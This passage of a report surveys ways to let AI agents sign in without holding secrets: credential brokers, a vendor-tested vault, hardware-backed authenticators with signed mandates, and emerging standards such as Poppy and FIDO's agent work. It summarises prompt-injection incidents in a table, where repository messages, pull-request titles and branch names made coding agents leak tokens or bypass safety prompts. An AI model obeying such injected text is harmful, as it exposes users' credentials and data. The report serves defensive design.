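5. The broker checks the request against the capability, adds the real key, sends the request itself and removes credentials from the reply.
6. It records the decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

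The broker would refuse a request to create an API key or change the refund account, because neither matches the capability. It can also compare a request's body with a fixed template. For SSH, it runs the command itself, accepts only approved commands with a limited number of arguments, and checks the remote machine's identity against a saved key.

Jin and colleagues compared their prototype, CapSeal, with two systems that gave the agent the secret directly. When prompts tried to extract an API key, both of the other systems revealed it every time and CapSeal never did. None of the three revealed an SSH key, so that test shows no advantage for CapSeal. The tests used fixed prompts and scripted drivers, so they don't show how often a live model would leak a key.

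The researchers also tried to make each of the three systems use its credential outside the permitted limits, and no attempt succeeded. The confidence interval for the success rate reaches 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 attempts. Because the attempts also failed against the two systems without a broker, the experiment doesn't show whether a broker prevents this misuse, which is the most important question for a signed-in agent.

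In tests on a local network without a live model, the broker added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. Nobody would notice that delay, since a computer-use agent can take several seconds to choose an action. Having to write accurate rules for every service is probably a bigger drawback. The design also assumes that no attacker has administrator control of the machine, and it doesn't support some existing SSH workflows.

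### A vault tested by its makers

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether code written by an agent could find a secret or send it to the wrong host. They work for Corvic AI and tested the company's own product, Security Vault. The agent's code names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that connector's host after they leave the code.

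The researchers ran 16 probes after fixing the expected result of each. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code contained no credential. They then found no secrets in the places where secrets usually turn up, including 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations. They also sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive, and no credential came back. A request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of a key, so the vault hadn't attached the GitHub credential to it.

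Storing a secret centrally doesn't guarantee that the software sends it in the form a service accepts. All 16 probes gave the expected security result and nothing leaked, but a second connector, to an economic data service, failed because the vault put the key in a request header and the service required it in the web address.

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, using their own judgement rather than measurements. They rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a connector with more power than its task needs fell only from 20 to 15, because a token that permits deleting files still permits it when a vault holds the token.

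The probes tested the vault's internal mechanisms and didn't include a model under attack. The researchers say the most valuable next test would be a standard prompt-injection benchmark. They also didn't test redirects, a compromised destination or tools that operate a browser, so the results can't be applied to computer use. Other companies sell similar brokers. Hypr says its gateway keeps the credentials, gives agents short-lived tokens for individual tools and has a supervisor approve sensitive actions with a passkey, according to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*.

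### Keys that stay in the hardware

A broker still stores a secret that works for anyone who steals it. A key inside a security chip avoids this, because the chip signs with the key without releasing it. Passkeys work this way, with a separate key for each site, and the browser restricts each key to its own site. They normally require a person to touch a sensor or enter a PIN, which an agent working alone can't do.

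*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes an equivalent for agents. A separate program on the computer controls the keys, one for each agent and service. The harness takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't choose which site a signature is for. A person signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, any actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.

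For an ordinary action, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs. If the action is listed as needing approval, such as changing the refund account, the authenticator first sends a summary to the person's device, and the person's approval covers only that action. The service checks the signature, the mandate and a counter that must rise each time, then issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key. The agent loses access if the mandate expires or an administrator revokes the credential. An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent, but never more than it has.

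Ganesan judges how the design would have handled five documented incidents:

| Incident | What happened | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP injection, 2025 | A message in a public code repository made an agent publish the contents of private ones | Contained, because the mandate names the repositories the agent may use |
| Comment and Control, 2026 | The title of a proposed code change made several coding agents leak secrets | Blocked, because the agents' environment holds no secrets |
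| Coding-agent exploits, 2025–2026 | Crafted branch names leaked tokens, and settings files bypassed safety prompts | Contained, because the rules run outside the agent |
| Nx "s1ngularity", 2025 | Malicious packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using installed AI tools to search for them | Blocked, because there are no credentials on disk |
| Shai-Hulud worm, 2025–2026 | A worm stole publishing tokens and spread through its victims' own packages | Blocked, because a person has to approve each publication |

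These are predictions about a system nobody has fully built. Ganesan reports no measurements of speed, usability or deployment, and the security analysis is informal. The predictions also assume that users write narrow mandates and that the old tokens are gone. A developer who gave an agent access to every repository would get little protection from the first attack, and an attacker could still steal a forgotten token left on disk.

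Hardware protects a key from copying better than from misuse. Malicious code on the same computer can't extract the key, but it can request a signature from the authenticator. The authenticator is meant to reject requests from any program it didn't launch. That check runs in software, and Ganesan concedes that an attacker with administrator access would defeat it. A misdirected agent can also do anything its mandate allows. Requiring fresh approvals limits the damage, but the approval fatigue described in the previous section can weaken this protection.

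### Why these methods fit APIs better than screens

All of these designs work best when each request specifies the action to be taken. An API request for the November invoices specifies the operation and the data, so a broker can check it against a rule. A computer-use agent may send only a click at a point 612 pixels from the left and 340 from the top. That click could open an invoice or delete a user, depending on what is on the page.

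A broker could inspect the requests the browser sends after each click, but rules strict enough to stop misuse would probably break the portal fairly often. Websites rarely document these requests, a single page may send dozens of them, and a routine update can change them all. The session cookie doesn't limit the agent either, since it normally allows everything the account can do.

OpenAI advises users to choose a connected app or plugin over the cloud browser when one supports the task directly. This is sensible because a connected app can often use a token with limited permissions. But people use computer-use agents largely for software that has no connected app or plugin.

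Desktop programs can be harder still. An old accounting program can't recognise a token or a signed mandate. Once the program is open, the agent has all the powers of the signed-in user, even if the harness typed the password from a placeholder. If the program has its own user roles, they are then the main limit on what the agent can do.

Websites may also treat an agent's login as an attack, because a login from an unfamiliar machine in a data centre looks much like one by a thief with a stolen password. The site may then ask for another code or lock the account. Some companies block agents deliberately. Help Net Security reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September 2026, and that in October JPMorgan Chase stopped outside agents from accessing customers' accounts directly.

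An agent that identifies itself may avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the cloud browser signs its web requests, so a site can verify that they come from ChatGPT and let them through. The signature doesn't show what the bookkeeper has authorised, and it doesn't reduce the agent's powers unless the site applies its own restrictions. However, PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI.

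### Standards under way in 2026

The standard closest to changing this is the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, led by Meta and the customer-service AI company Sierra. According to its website, a company can currently only block an agent or let it do anything the user can, and Poppy adds levels of access in between.

Under Poppy, a participating company publishes a file that tells agents what it offers. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* says that an agent can start as a guest, for example to ask about a returns policy. For anything involving an account, the customer can sign in on the company's own page and choose whether the agent may only read or also make changes. Companies can let agents use ordinary web pages as well as APIs, so Poppy is more relevant to computer use than most of the designs above.

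*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software that implements an October draft. The software ties the session to the agent's key, keeps the person's credentials away from any model, and issues access tokens that can be narrowed or revoked. A company can also ask the customer to approve an important action, and the approval covers only the exact version proposed.

Read-only access would suit the invoice job well. Permission to make changes is much broader and could let the agent both order paper and replace the refund account. The Paypers lists more detailed permissions as a possible addition.

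Version 1.0 was out by mid-November, with more than 100 design partners. According to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), Sierra says that every Shopify store publishes a Poppy file automatically and that Muse looks for one on each site it visits. But the three Shopify stores checked on 17 November, along with the financial company Mercury, were still publishing version 0.4, which an agent built only for 1.0 can't use. Signed approvals and payments tied to them were still planned.

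On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, announced a working group on agent authentication. The group aims to let agents sign in without holding the user's raw credentials and to let users review and revoke that access (*Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, FIDO Alliance, 2026). Its specifications are still in development.

The internet standards group responsible for OAuth is also reconsidering some of its assumptions for agents, according to *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026). Many of the proposals under discussion have no official standing yet. One related draft, *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), would give each agent its own identity and have it sign every request.

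The US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on agent identity in February and received about 650 responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST has seen people share too many credentials with their agents and is considering credentials that exist only while a task needs them. NIST plans to cover consumers as well as businesses.

These standards work only if the website or software the agent signs in to supports them. A large shop may add support to keep customers who use agents, but a small supplier has less reason to rebuild its portal, and the maker of an old accounting program may no longer exist. Without that support, the most practical way to limit an agent is still to give it a separate account with few permissions, if the software lets the bookkeeper create one.
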